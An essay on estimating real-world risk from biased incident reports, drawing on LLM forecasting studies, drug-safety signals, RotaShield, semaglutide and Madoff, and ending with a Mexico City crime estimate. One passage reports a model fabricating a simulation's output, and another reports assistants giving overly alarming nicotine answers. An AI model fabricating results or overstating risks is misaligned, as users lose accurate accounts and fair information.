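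Telling a model to count each source only once can also make it discard useful evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. When a source's three reports agreed, they were worth three independent reports if their errors were unrelated, 1.7 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3, and one if the reports were copies. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. When the reports were copies, the instruction improved the answers of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

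For incident reports, the agent can avoid this loss by treating whether an event happened and how many events there were as separate questions. Three journalists who each interviewed the victim give better evidence that a robbery happened than one journalist does, so the agent should use all three articles to judge whether it happened, but add only one robbery to its count.

### When silence is evidence

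Finding no reports is reassuring only if the agent would probably have found some in a dangerous place. Suppose a small resort averages either 3 incidents a year or 0.3, and the agent initially gives the higher rate a 20% probability. If the press covers 95% of incidents, as it might with drownings, finding no reports from the past year lowers that probability to 2%. If the press covers 5%, as it might with food poisoning, the probability falls only to 18%. For rare harms, a lack of reports is therefore strong evidence of safety only when nearly all incidents are reported and the agent's search would find those reports.

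Models are poor at judging whether a record is complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 2,500 pairs of records. In one example, the question is whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The answer is no if the phrase is missing from the official index of all titles, but unknown if the model has seen only the top 20 search results and none of them contains it. Web searches for incident reports are nearly always incomplete in the same way.

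The models had the most trouble when they had to infer from the type of source whether the record was complete. Depending on the model and the prompt, they answered correctly for 82% to 100% of complete records but 0% to 28% of partial ones. They usually answered "no" to both. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" by default cut its unjustified "no" answers across the whole test from 27% to 13%, but raised its unnecessary "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%.

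A more specific instruction worked on part of the test that used real drug labels. The models saw one complete subsection of a label's warnings that lacked a certain phrase, and had to recognize that the phrase might appear elsewhere in the warnings. With a plain prompt, Claude Haiku recognized this 41% of the time and Gemma 11%. When the prompt explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, all three models recognized it every time. With the same prompt, Gemma was still wrong about almost every partial list of conference papers, so an agent would do better to record what each source covers than to rely on the prompt alone.

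### How people handle selected evidence

People often neglect how their evidence was selected, even when they know the exact selection rule. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested this in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more for estimating the average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added others only if needed to reach three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin.

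In one round, people who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, and such numbers average 70, so the best estimate was (520 + 140)/6 = 110. The median answer was 120. In a control group, the computer also displayed a 70 in place of each hidden number, and the median answer was 110. People could therefore do the arithmetic when something on the screen stood for the missing numbers.

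Across all rounds, answers fell on average roughly halfway between the correct estimate and the average of the visible numbers. But few people consistently made a partial correction. Among participants with a stable approach, 87% either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers. Feedback after each round didn't help. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer had not revealed reduced the neglect by about half, which suggests that many participants had not thought about them.

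Enke compares the hidden numbers to headlines that nobody writes, such as "No terror attack in Afghanistan today." An agent's instructions could include a similar hint, such as telling it to ask what it would have found if the city were safe. The experiment doesn't show that this would work on a model, but it would take little effort to try.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, studied a related error, double counting, in which people treat reports with a shared source as if they were independent. Enke groups that work with other experiments in which people default to averaging what they see. Someone who double counts will treat five articles about one robbery as five robberies. If they also ignore reporting bias, they will overlook the visitors who had nothing to write about.

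### How models handle it

Current models can do the arithmetic of updating when given the likelihoods. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an invented science with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt stated how likely each class was at the start and how likely each result was for each class. The models' updates were far from correct without extended reasoning, but recent models came very close to the exact answer when they used it, and Gemma-4-31B identified the protein as well as exact calculation did. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made up the simulation's output, but it came close to the right answer once it could run code.

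Answers also became more consistent when the models gave related probabilities in the same conversation. In separate conversations, their probabilities contradicted one another in more than half of the cases for almost every model and type of test. Within one conversation, Gemini's probabilities contradicted one another in 10% of cases and Gemma's in one case out of 30. An agent should therefore estimate the chance of finding its reports under each hypothesis in the same conversation.

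With incident reports, however, the agent isn't given the likelihoods. It has to estimate how probable the reports would be if the city were safe, and forecasting studies suggest that models often fail to do this when they read the news.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, had small open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, forecast the outcomes of 500 yes-or-no questions from prediction websites. The answer was "yes" for only 15%. The average forecast was 0.20 when the system retrieved no articles and 0.46 when it retrieved three to five. That comparison alone proves little, because events that attract coverage may be more likely. But giving Qwen2.5-7B access to news on the same 500 questions raised its average forecast from 0.33 to 0.49 and worsened its Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. Answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127.

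Adding five balanced articles to each question also raised the forecasts, by 3 to 7 percentage points depending on the system. The models seem to have treated coverage itself as a sign that an event would happen. Labelling an article as the work of a major news agency or an obscure website made almost no difference to its effect on the forecast.

Two methods reduced the problem. When Lu and Zhang told Qwen to consider base rates and discount speculation, and also gave it fewer articles, its score with news improved to 0.184. Because they made both changes at once, it's unclear which helped more. Taking the median of separate forecasts, one from each article and one made without any, improved the score from 0.250 to 0.222. These models are much weaker than today's best, so the effect may be a different size in current ones.

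Larger models have had related problems. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 forecasting questions, with and without up to ten news snippets. With the snippets, average accuracy fell only from 64% to 62%, but it rose from 47% to 59% on finance and fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment. Each subject had only 25 questions, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

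Karkar and Chopra describe three kinds of error that news introduced, all of which could affect a question about danger:

- **Giving too much weight to recent news.** A model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on a certain day. It changed its answer after reading about "record highs".
- **Treating rumours as events.** A model was 85% confident that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. It switched to "yes" after reading that such an increase was likely, although no one had put it into effect. Similarly, a warning about a possible crime wave is not a count of crimes.
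- **Losing track of the subject.** Asked when applications to a programme called MATS would open, a model read about the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered about that instead. An agent could likewise add robberies from a city's whole region to its count for the centre.

Despite these results, agents still have reason to search. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) collected 15,000 forecasts from ten models on 150 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. Each model answered at five points in a market's life, with and without web search. The study compared the models' Brier scores with those of the market's own prices, on a scale where 0 means equal to the market and negative scores are worse. Search improved every model's overall score, by between 0.14 and 0.59, and lowered scores in only 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time.

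Search helped all ten models on economic statistics, which official agencies publish regularly, but it hurt seven of them on politics. On politics, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search (−0.005) but fell to −0.484 with it, a Brier score almost 50% worse than the market's. Lee and colleagues suggest that public web pages may lack the information that matters for political questions. Selective news coverage could also contribute, but the study didn't test for it.

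None of these forecasting studies isolates reporting bias, since they measure the total effect of news on forecasts. But together with the results on arithmetic, they suggest where an agent needs help. Before it opens any incident report, the agent can write down how many people face the risk, two or more plausible rates, a range for the reporting probability, and the number of reports it would expect to find at each rate. After the search, it can enter the number of distinct events and whether the count was complete, and let code do the update. The update then compares five robbery stories with the five that the agent already expected from the safer city.

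## When the alarming reports are right

The update in the robbery example relied on a sound base rate and a reasonable estimate of how many robberies reach the news. If either is badly wrong, an agent that discounts alarming reports can miss a real danger. This error, called overcorrection, is hard to spot because the answer will look calm and carefully reasoned.

### Where discounting fails

A new hazard has no base rate of its own. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) page *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield in studies before regulators licensed it in 1998. The vaccine later proved to cause a bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants. At that rate, there was about a 50% chance that the studies would include no case caused by the vaccine. An agent can borrow a rate from similar products,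 but it should give a wide range and revise its estimate substantially in response to early reports.

A recent change can make an old rate useless. Visitors to the invented city normally suffer about 17 attacks a month, including unreported ones. Suppose the police go on strike, and the agent finds accounts of 40 different attacks in the following month. Heavier coverage can't explain a count of 40, because it is more than twice the usual total. If attacks are independent, the chance of at least 40 in a month at the old rate is about one in a million. The agent should therefore use the new count instead of last year's figure. With about 167,000 visitors a month, the risk is at least 1 in 4,200 per visit.

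Discounting also goes wrong when victims hide what happened to them, as many do after a sexual assault or an embarrassing fraud. If only 2% come forward, five published cases imply about 250 in total, so an agent that discounts them as it would news of street robberies will lower its estimate when it should raise it.

A correct base rate can still be wrong for the user. Suppose a drug causes a serious bleed in 1 in 10,000 users, and 18 of the 20 published cases involve people who also took a blood thinner. If only 5% of the drug's users take a blood thinner, and doctors report bleeds equally often in both groups, the risk is about 1 in 560 for people on blood thinners and 1 in 95,000 for everyone else. The reports are weak evidence of the overall rate, but they show that a user on blood thinners needs a different reference class.

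Finally, past averages can miss rare, very large losses. Imagine a type of fund that gains 0.4% in a normal month but has a 1 in 200 chance each month of losing everything. About 55% of such funds would get through ten years without a loss. Yet the expected return is 0.995 × 0.4% − 0.005 × 100%, or about −0.1% a month. An agent that looked only at a surviving fund's record would find 120 good months and might dismiss a report of a similar fund's collapse as an isolated case.

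### How drug regulators use biased reports

Although databases of side-effect reports are incomplete and have no denominator, regulators can still find warnings in them by comparing the reports with one another. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, describe a simple way to do this. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of a drug's reports that mention a certain reaction, divided by the same share for other drugs. For example:

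| | Reports of the reaction | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The reaction appears in 40/1,000, or 4%, of the drug's reports and 1,000/100,000, or 1%, of the others. The ratio is 4.

The drug's other reports partly make up for the missing denominator. If only one in twenty of the drug's reactions is reported, the 40 and the 1,000 shrink by the same factor, and their ratio stays the same. This works as long as doctors and patients are about equally likely to report each kind of reaction.

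Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal, meaning a possible hazard worth examining, if it had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and in the example it is about 85. They applied these criteria to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in the UK and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably effects of the patients' existing disease, and 17% needed further evaluation.

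It can also find them early. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tested a similar method on its own database. PharmTech's *EMA database aids safety monitoring* reports that the method could have detected the problem earlier than routine monitoring in about 54% of cases with an important reaction.

The ratio compares shares of reports, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk, or that 4% of its users have the reaction. The 40 cases could come from 10,000 users or 10 million. The ratio also depends on unrelated complaints. If a new coating on the pill prevented nausea and halved the drug's total reports to 500, the same 40 cases would make up 8% of them, and the ratio would double to 8 even though the risk of the reaction had not changed. Reports about another drug can also hide a signal. If 3,000 more reports of the reaction arrived about a different drug, the share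 for other drugs would rise to 3.9%, and the ratio would drop to about 1. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of these methods, therefore warns against treating the lack of a signal as proof of safety.

According to the review, experts should read the individual reports and look for other explanations before they treat a high ratio as a safety problem. The method suits rare conditions that drugs often cause, such as certain severe skin reactions. It is weaker for common conditions such as heart attacks, because doctors are less likely to suspect a drug. The painkiller rofecoxib caused heart attacks, and research cited in the review suggests that insurance claims and medical records could have revealed this about four years before side-effect reports did.

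Publicity inflates the ratio when it makes people more likely to report a particular reaction. If a television programme tripled the 40 reports to 120 and left the other 960 unchanged, the reaction would make up 11% of the drug's reports, and the ratio would rise from 4 to 11. Publicity doesn't always raise the ratio. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* examined 31 drugs before and after FDA safety alerts, and the ratio rose for 14 and fell for 17. Its conclusion that the bias does not exist in the database is too strong, because a few of the alerts had a strong and immediate effect. An agent should check whether the reports came before or after the publicity.

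An agent could use the same comparison outside medicine. If 10% of forum complaints about one city mention spiked drinks, compared with 1% for other cities, that is a good reason to look for police or hospital figures on spiking, but it doesn't mean visitors have a 10% risk of being spiked.

### RotaShield

RotaShield protected infants against rotavirus, the most common cause of severe gastroenteritis in young children. The obstruction the vaccine caused, intussusception, occurs when one segment of the bowel folds into another. In trials of several rotavirus vaccines before licensing, intussusception affected 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, but the package insert listed the condition as a possible side effect.

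By July 7, 1999, VAERS, the US system for reporting reactions to vaccines, had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compared these reports with the number of cases expected by coincidence. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals had admitted 51 of every 100,000 infants a year with intussusception. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June, and the weeks following each dose add up to about 29,000 years. About 15 infants would therefore have fallen ill within a week of a dose even if the vaccine were harmless, and VAERS had only 11 reports of such cases.

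An agent could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong. But 15 was the expected number of cases, not of reports. If half of all cases reached VAERS, coincidence would produce about 7 reports, and if a tenth did, it would produce 1 or 2. There was already a hint that the reporting probability was low. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* notes that VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after other vaccines in the previous eight years, although infants receive many vaccines at the age when the condition is most common. (Doctors may have reported it more readily after RotaShield, because the package insert mentioned it.)

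The timing was also suspicious. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, all between the third and seventh days. Reporting bias could account for some of the clustering within a week, because doctors are more likely to blame a vaccine for an illness that soon follows it. But a doctor would have been at least as likely to suspect the vaccine if the illness had begun on the first or second day, and no reported case began then.

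Early data from two other sources also suggested a higher risk after vaccination. At Kaiser Permanente, a health care organization in Northern California, the rate of intussusception in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among unvaccinated infants. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after a dose was 292. Both post-dose rates were very uncertain because they were based on one case at Kaiser and three in Minnesota. After adjusting for age, Kaiser's researchers estimated that the risk in that week was 5.7 times as high as for unvaccinated infants, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 50.

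On July 16, CDC recommended postponing vaccination until November, while stating that the data did not establish that the vaccine was the cause. More data would be available within months, and the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a short delay would do little harm.

Two larger studies confirmed the risk. One compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 similar infants in 19 states and found that the risk three to seven days after the first dose was 37 times that of unvaccinated infants. The other followed 463,277 children, including 56,253 who had received RotaShield, and put the figure at 30 times. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

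By the end of that year, VAERS had 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August, and medical records confirmed 95 of them. The suspension had evidently prompted many doctors to report earlier cases, so the publicity revealed real cases. CDC cites an estimate that about half of all cases still went unreported. If so, the 15 reports in early July represented only about one case in 15.

The 30-fold increase applied to a rare condition and lasted only a few days. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. By comparison, 1 in 2,000 to 3,000 infants develops intussusception from other causes before the age of one. US advisers withdrew their recommendation partly because they believed oral rehydration could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus. The same risk might have been worth taking in places where rotavirus killed many children. An agent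 that recognizes that an alarming report is right still has to report how large the risk is.

### Two alarms about the same drugs

RotaShield is famous because the alarming reports about it were right, so it can't show how often such reports are right. Two recent alarms about semaglutide, the active ingredient in the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, ended differently.

The first concerned NAION, an eye condition that can cause vision loss. Danish regulators received their first reports in the summer of 2024 and had 28 by the end of May 2025, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* (2025). After two studies of Danish health registers, the agency asked for a European review. EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) reports that semaglutide roughly doubles the risk in adults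 with type 2 diabetes, adding about one case for every 10,000 people who take it for a year.

The second alarm concerned suicidal thoughts. In 2023, a Reuters review found 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour since 2010 among patients taking semaglutide or similar drugs (KSL, *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*). *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* then found a disproportionate share of such reports for semaglutide and called for "urgent clarification". The FDA (2026) pooled 91 trials covering 107,910 patients and found no increased risk compared with a placebo. It also found no increase in self-harm among 1.16 million new users of these drugs compared with 1.08 million new users of another type of diabetes drug. In January 2026 it asked manufacturers to remove the suicide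 warning from their labels.

An agent that trusted the larger number of reports would have believed the wrong warning. The two sets of reports came from different countries and periods, so their sizes were not comparable. Studies that counted both users and cases settled both questions. The signal can persist after such studies. In *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide*, Scavone, Cerasuolo and colleagues (2026) found that the odds of a report being about suicide or self-injury were still 2.7 times as high for semaglutide as for the newer drug tirzepatide. They stress that this does not show that either drug causes suicidal behaviour. An agent that finds a signal should therefore search for later studies before passing on the warning.

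### The Madoff warnings

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. Reuters' *Blistering report faults SEC for Madoff misses* (2009) puts its size at $65 billion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received six substantive complaints about Madoff between June 1992 and December 2008, and conducted three examinations and two investigations. Its inspector general later concluded that none of the five was thorough or competent, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*.

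Before the collapse, an agent would have had several apparent reasons to discount the complaints. Few funds are frauds, Madoff's invented statements showed steady gains, and five SEC inquiries had found no fraud. But the value of those findings depended on what the SEC's staff had checked. If each inquiry had an independent 80% chance of exposing a fraud, only about 1 fraud in 3,000 would survive all five, so five clean results would be very reassuring. If each had only a 5% chance because nobody verified the trades, 77% of frauds would survive, and the clean results would be almost no evidence that the fund was honest.

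A check with a third party would have exposed Madoff's scheme. At one point he claimed to hold $2.5 billion of shares, while outside records showed less than $18 million. Many honest funds presumably attract complaints too, so an agent should not treat every accusation as proof. It should look for a claim an outsider can verify, such as that an independent firm holds the fund's assets.

### Whether to lean towards alarm

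Missing a danger often does much more harm than raising a false alarm, which suggests that an assistant should lean towards alarm. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) makes a similar argument about people and animals. Mistaking a stick for a snake does little harm, but the opposite mistake can be fatal. When the odds are uncertain and one mistake is more harmful, a bias towards the less harmful one can be the better strategy. Engineers make smoke alarms so sensitive that burnt toast sets them off, because failing to detect a fire would be far worse.

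The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse gives a general rule in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). A defence is worth using when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents:

cost of the defence < expected harm without it − expected harm with it

Suppose a traveller faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss valued at 1,000,000. The expected loss is 1,000,000/10,000 = 100, so a precaution that costs 50 and removes the risk is worth taking. If 10,000 such travellers took it, they would spend 500,000 and prevent, on average, one loss of 1,000,000. The other 9,999 precautions would prove unnecessary. A precaution that removed only 40% of the risk would prevent an expected loss of 40, so it would not be worth 50.

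This calculation also shows why the agent doesn't need to lean towards alarm, despite the argument for doing so. The precaution is justified at the true probability, so the agent can be cautious in its decision without exaggerating the risk. Johnson and colleagues call this option "cautious-action policies". They explain that evolution might have produced biased beliefs instead because brains have limited information and time, and a bias may be quicker and take less effort than a calculation. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The subtleties of error management*, likewise argue that the case for biased beliefs depends on limits to how well people can form accurate ones.

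Exaggerating the probability would also distort other decisions that depend on it. If the agent raised the risk tenfold to 1 in 1,000, the traveller would calculate an expected loss of 1,000 and might spend 900 to avoid a true expected loss of 100. A cautious traveller who then added a safety margin would count the same caution twice. It is also often unclear which answer is the cautious one. For example, overstating a heart drug's side effects may lead a patient to stop taking it and have a heart attack.

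The reply is weakest when users read only the verdict. Someone who asks "Is this safe?" and reads "Yes, the risk is only 1 in 10,000" may never consider a precaution. A one-word verdict, like a smoke alarm, has only two outputs, so the threshold between them has to reflect how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The agent should therefore include the advice in the verdict and keep the number accurate: "An attack is unlikely, at about 1 in 10,000, but this inexpensive precaution is worth taking."

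The agent may also not know how much the user stands to lose, in which case it can give the risk at which a precaution breaks even. If the precaution costs 50, that risk is 1 in 20,000 for a user who values the loss at 1,000,000 and 1 in 4,000 for a user who values it at 200,000.

An agent can also underestimate a risk by reporting only the most likely rate. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk of losing 1,000,000 is 1 in 100,000, and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. Using only the likelier rate, the expected loss is 10. Averaging the two rates by their probabilities gives a risk of about 1 in 9,200 and an expected loss of 109, which can justify a precaution that an expected loss of 10 would not. The higher figure doesn't exaggerate the risk, because it includes the chance that the situation is much worse than it seems. If tests show that an agent regularly underestimates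 a kind of risk, its developers should correct its estimates by the measured error instead of telling it to sound more worried.

### Signs that an agent should stop discounting

Any of the following is a reason to investigate further before dismissing alarming reports:

- The number of separate events is higher than the base rate would predict even if every event were reported. The agent should look for a recent change and base its estimate on newer data.
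- The cases share a detail that reporting bias doesn't easily explain, such as the same delay after a dose or the same taxi company. A search for that detail may reveal the cause and who is exposed.
- Sources that collect data in different ways agree, such as side-effect reports and hospital records. Several articles based on the same reports do not count.
- The reassuring evidence comes from a source that probably could not have detected the harm, such as a small trial or an inquiry that never checked the accounts.
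- A warning includes a specific claim that nobody seems to have checked. If the agent can't check it either, it should tell the user who could.
- Victims have a strong reason to stay silent. Anonymous surveys are then likely to be more informative than news or police figures.
- Most of the victims share a feature with the user that is uncommon among everyone exposed. The agent should look for a rate for that group, or ask the user about the feature if it isn't sure.
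- The possible loss is ruinous or irreversible, and avoiding it is cheap. This doesn't make the harm more likely, but the agent can recommend the precaution before it has settled the probability.

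## Answering the user: a city, a drug and an investment

An agent can correct its estimate and still mislead the user by the way it words the answer. Suppose it has found that a visitor to the invented city has a 1 in 10,000 chance of suffering a violent attack. A good answer might read:

> A violent attack is unlikely, at about 1 in 10,000 visits. A resident runs about the same risk in a week. The true figure could be as high as 1 in 5,000, because some victims never go to the police. The risk is higher for people who go out late at night. You will find many stories of attacks online. Most are probably true, but visitors who had no trouble rarely write about it.

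This answer names the harm, gives an absolute risk with its denominator, compares it with something familiar, gives a range, mentions what would change the risk for this user, and explains why the search results look worse than the estimate. The explanation is easy to leave out, but without it, a user who has seen the headlines may think a low number means the agent missed them. With an investment, the agent may instead need to explain why sellers' pages make it look better than the estimate does.

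The agent should take the most care with the comparison. It should choose one with a similar exposure and, if possible, use the option the user would otherwise choose. The user learns little from "safer than driving" unless the agent also gives the length of the drive.

### Absolute and relative risk

An absolute risk is the chance that a harm happens, and a relative risk is the ratio of two such chances. If a drug raises the chance of a blood clot from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the relative risk is 2, and journalists will call it a doubling. The relative risk is also 2 if the chance rises from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10. But of every 10,000 people who take the drug, one extra person is harmed in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

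In October 1995, British regulators warned that newer contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of blood clots. The absolute increase was about 1 woman in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 additional abortions the following year.

In the Cochrane review *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, Akl and colleagues (2011) examined experiments on how the format of a risk statistic affects readers. People judged a treatment's benefit to be larger and more persuasive when they read the relative reduction in risk instead of the absolute one, although they understood the two formats about equally well.

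Relative risks are still useful in the agent's own calculations because they often carry over from one group to another better than absolute risks do. If a drug doubles a risk and the user's risk without it is 1 in 1,000, the agent can estimate and report one extra case per 1,000 people like the user. Absolute risks can also mislead when they cover an unrealistically short exposure. A risk of 1 in 40,000 per day sounds negligible, but it adds up to about 1 in 110 over a year.

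### How assistants answer now

Assistants often leave out the rate. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, put 178 health queries to the AI search services Google AI Overviews and Perplexity, including some about the complications of 28 medical procedures. Only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's included any figure for how often complications occur, and only 6% and 10% mentioned the procedure's benefits. A patient given an accurate list of complications without rates can't tell whether a complication affects one patient in ten or one in ten thousand.

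The wording of the query also changed which evidence the user saw. Wong and colleagues asked why each procedure was safe and, separately, why it was dangerous. On a scale from 0 (no pages in common) to 1 (the same pages), the overlap between the pages cited in the two answers averaged 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If each answer cited seven pages, an overlap of 0.16 would mean they shared about two. Even when both answers cited the same page, they drew on very different parts of it, so one user could see only the risks described on a balanced page while another saw only the benefits.

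Vague words also caused problems. One answer described a "significant increase" in undiagnosed diabetes where the source gave a rise from 10.3% to 11.6%. In the source, "significant" meant that the rise was unlikely to be due to chance, but many readers would take it to mean "large". A query about "common failures" of a type of hernia surgery returned the most frequent kinds of failure, but not how often the surgery fails.

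GPT-4o classified the answers, and the researchers spot-checked them. Both services have changed since then, so the percentages may no longer hold. Wong and colleagues also consider the objection that a service should give users only what they ask for. A patient who asks about complications may already know the benefits, and extra material could clutter the answer. Wong and colleagues reply that people tend to search for health information that confirms their beliefs. The objection is also weak for risk questions because adding a frequency, such as "in about 1 patient in 500", takes only a few words.

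A small informal test in 2026 found that AI answers about nicotine were often too alarming. One person put ten questions about smoking and its alternatives to free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, then scored the 40 answers. Twenty-eight contained at least one factual error, and 35 had framing that was at least slightly misleading, usually because it made the alternatives seem worse than the evidence suggests. All four assistants correctly described vaping as safer than smoking, but they often went on to compare it with using no nicotine at all, which is not the choice facing a smoker who has failed to quit. The counts are rough because there was only one scorer and each assistant got each question only once.

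A list of complications without rates arguably falls short of guidelines that AI developers have already published. In its constitution for Claude models, released in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated and to avoid creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models not to withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding, and to express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does. To meet these standards, a model still needs a way to find the rate, as in the three cases below.

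### A week in Mexico City

Suppose a user asks, "Is Mexico City dangerous? I'm going for a week." The agent chooses to look up the risks of being killed by another person and of suffering a serious crime such as robbery. It searches for the counts in Spanish, the language of the official tables. Useful queries include "defunciones por homicidio 2025 Ciudad de México" (homicide deaths) and "llegada de turistas a hotel Ciudad de México 2025" (tourist arrivals at hotels).

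INEGI's *Defunciones por homicidio* (2026), from Mexico's national statistics office, lists 817 presumed homicides registered in Mexico City in 2025 and a population of 9,358,381. For a resident, the risk is:

817 / 9,358,381 = 8.7 per 100,000 per year

8.7 per 100,000 × 7/365 = 0.17 per 100,000 per week, or about 1 in 600,000

The 2025 count is preliminary. The final count for 2024 was 978, which gives about 1 in 500,000 per week.

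The victims may include visitors, who are not part of the 9.4 million residents, so the agent should check how much leaving them out changes the rate. The Mexico City tourism ministry's bulletin, *El turismo en la Ciudad de México* (2026), reports 15.6 million hotel guests in 2025, 4.4 million of them from abroad. It doesn't give their length of stay, but it shows that guests filled an average of 67.9% of the city's 62,279 hotel rooms, or about 42,000 rooms a night. With two people in each room, there would be about 85,000 guests a night, less than 1% of the resident population, so leaving them out hardly changes the rate.

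A resident's risk may still differ from a visitor's. As a second check, the agent can use deaths of US citizens, although the available figures cover all of Mexico. Fox News' *Americans considering spring break vacation in Mexico warned of murder spike* cites State Department data showing 25 homicides of US citizens there in the first half of 2022. Travel2Latam's *Mexico expects to receive more than 14 million foreign tourists in 2025* reports that 9.55 million US tourists arrived by air in the first eight months of 2025, which is about 7.2 million per six months:

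25 / 7,200,000 = about 1 in 290,000 per visit

The two figures come from different years, so this is only a rough check. It probably overstates the risk to tourists, because the victims can include US citizens who lived in Mexico or arrived by land, and the denominator leaves those people out. Still, it suggests that the figure for residents doesn't greatly understate the risk to visitors. The agent could reasonably give a range from 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 1.2 million, where the lower risk assumes that a visitor is half as likely as a resident to be a victim.

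The user's sex would change the estimate. Across Mexico, the homicide rate in 2025 was 38.4 per 100,000 for men and 4.7 for women. If the ratio between the sexes is the same in Mexico City, the weekly risk is about 1 in 330,000 for a male resident and 1 in 2.7 million for a female resident.

Robbery is harder to estimate. Consejo Ciudadano (2026), a citizens' council in Mexico City, reports 25,179 "high-impact" crimes there in 2025, a category that includes robbery, rape, kidnapping and vehicle theft. That is 274 per 100,000 residents per year, or about 1 in 19,000 per week.

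These are only the crimes for which prosecutors opened an investigation file. Vanguardia's *Solo uno de cada 100 delitos en México tuvo una resolución positiva* (2026) reports from the national victim survey that victims told the authorities about only 9 in 100 crimes in 2025. Some of those reports never led to a file, and Piz's *ENVIPE* (2026) puts the share of crimes without a file at 93.4%. If that share applied to high-impact crimes in the capital, the true number would be about 15 times the recorded one (1/(1 − 0.934)), and the weekly risk would be about 1 in 1,300.

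The figure of 1 in 1,300 is probably too high, so the agent should treat it as pessimistic. The survey covers all of Mexico and includes a lot of fraud and extortion, which victims may be less likely to report than a stolen car. Some of the recorded crimes, such as burglaries of homes and businesses, also can't happen to a tourist.

Which harm the agent counts affects the answer more than any of these corrections. INEGI's *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización y Percepción sobre Seguridad Pública (ENVIPE)* (2025) estimated 34,918 crimes of all kinds per 100,000 adults in Mexico in 2024, or about one crime a week for every 150 adults. An agent could therefore call the weekly risk 1 in 150 or 1 in 600,000, depending on how it interpreted "dangerous".

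When it turns to incident reports and warnings, the agent will find plenty of alarming material:

- The Fox News article quotes a claim that "anywhere in Mexico outside the resort is highly dangerous".
- U.S. Embassy in Mexico's *Security Alert* (2026) concerns a shooting in April at the Teotihuacan pyramids, a tourist site outside the city. The shooting doesn't belong in a count for Mexico City, but it is relevant to a visitor who plans a day trip there.
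- Western Standard reports that Mexico accounted for 52 of 297 cases of violent crime against Canadian travellers worldwide in one year, more than any other country. Without the number of Canadian visitors to each country, this doesn't give a risk.

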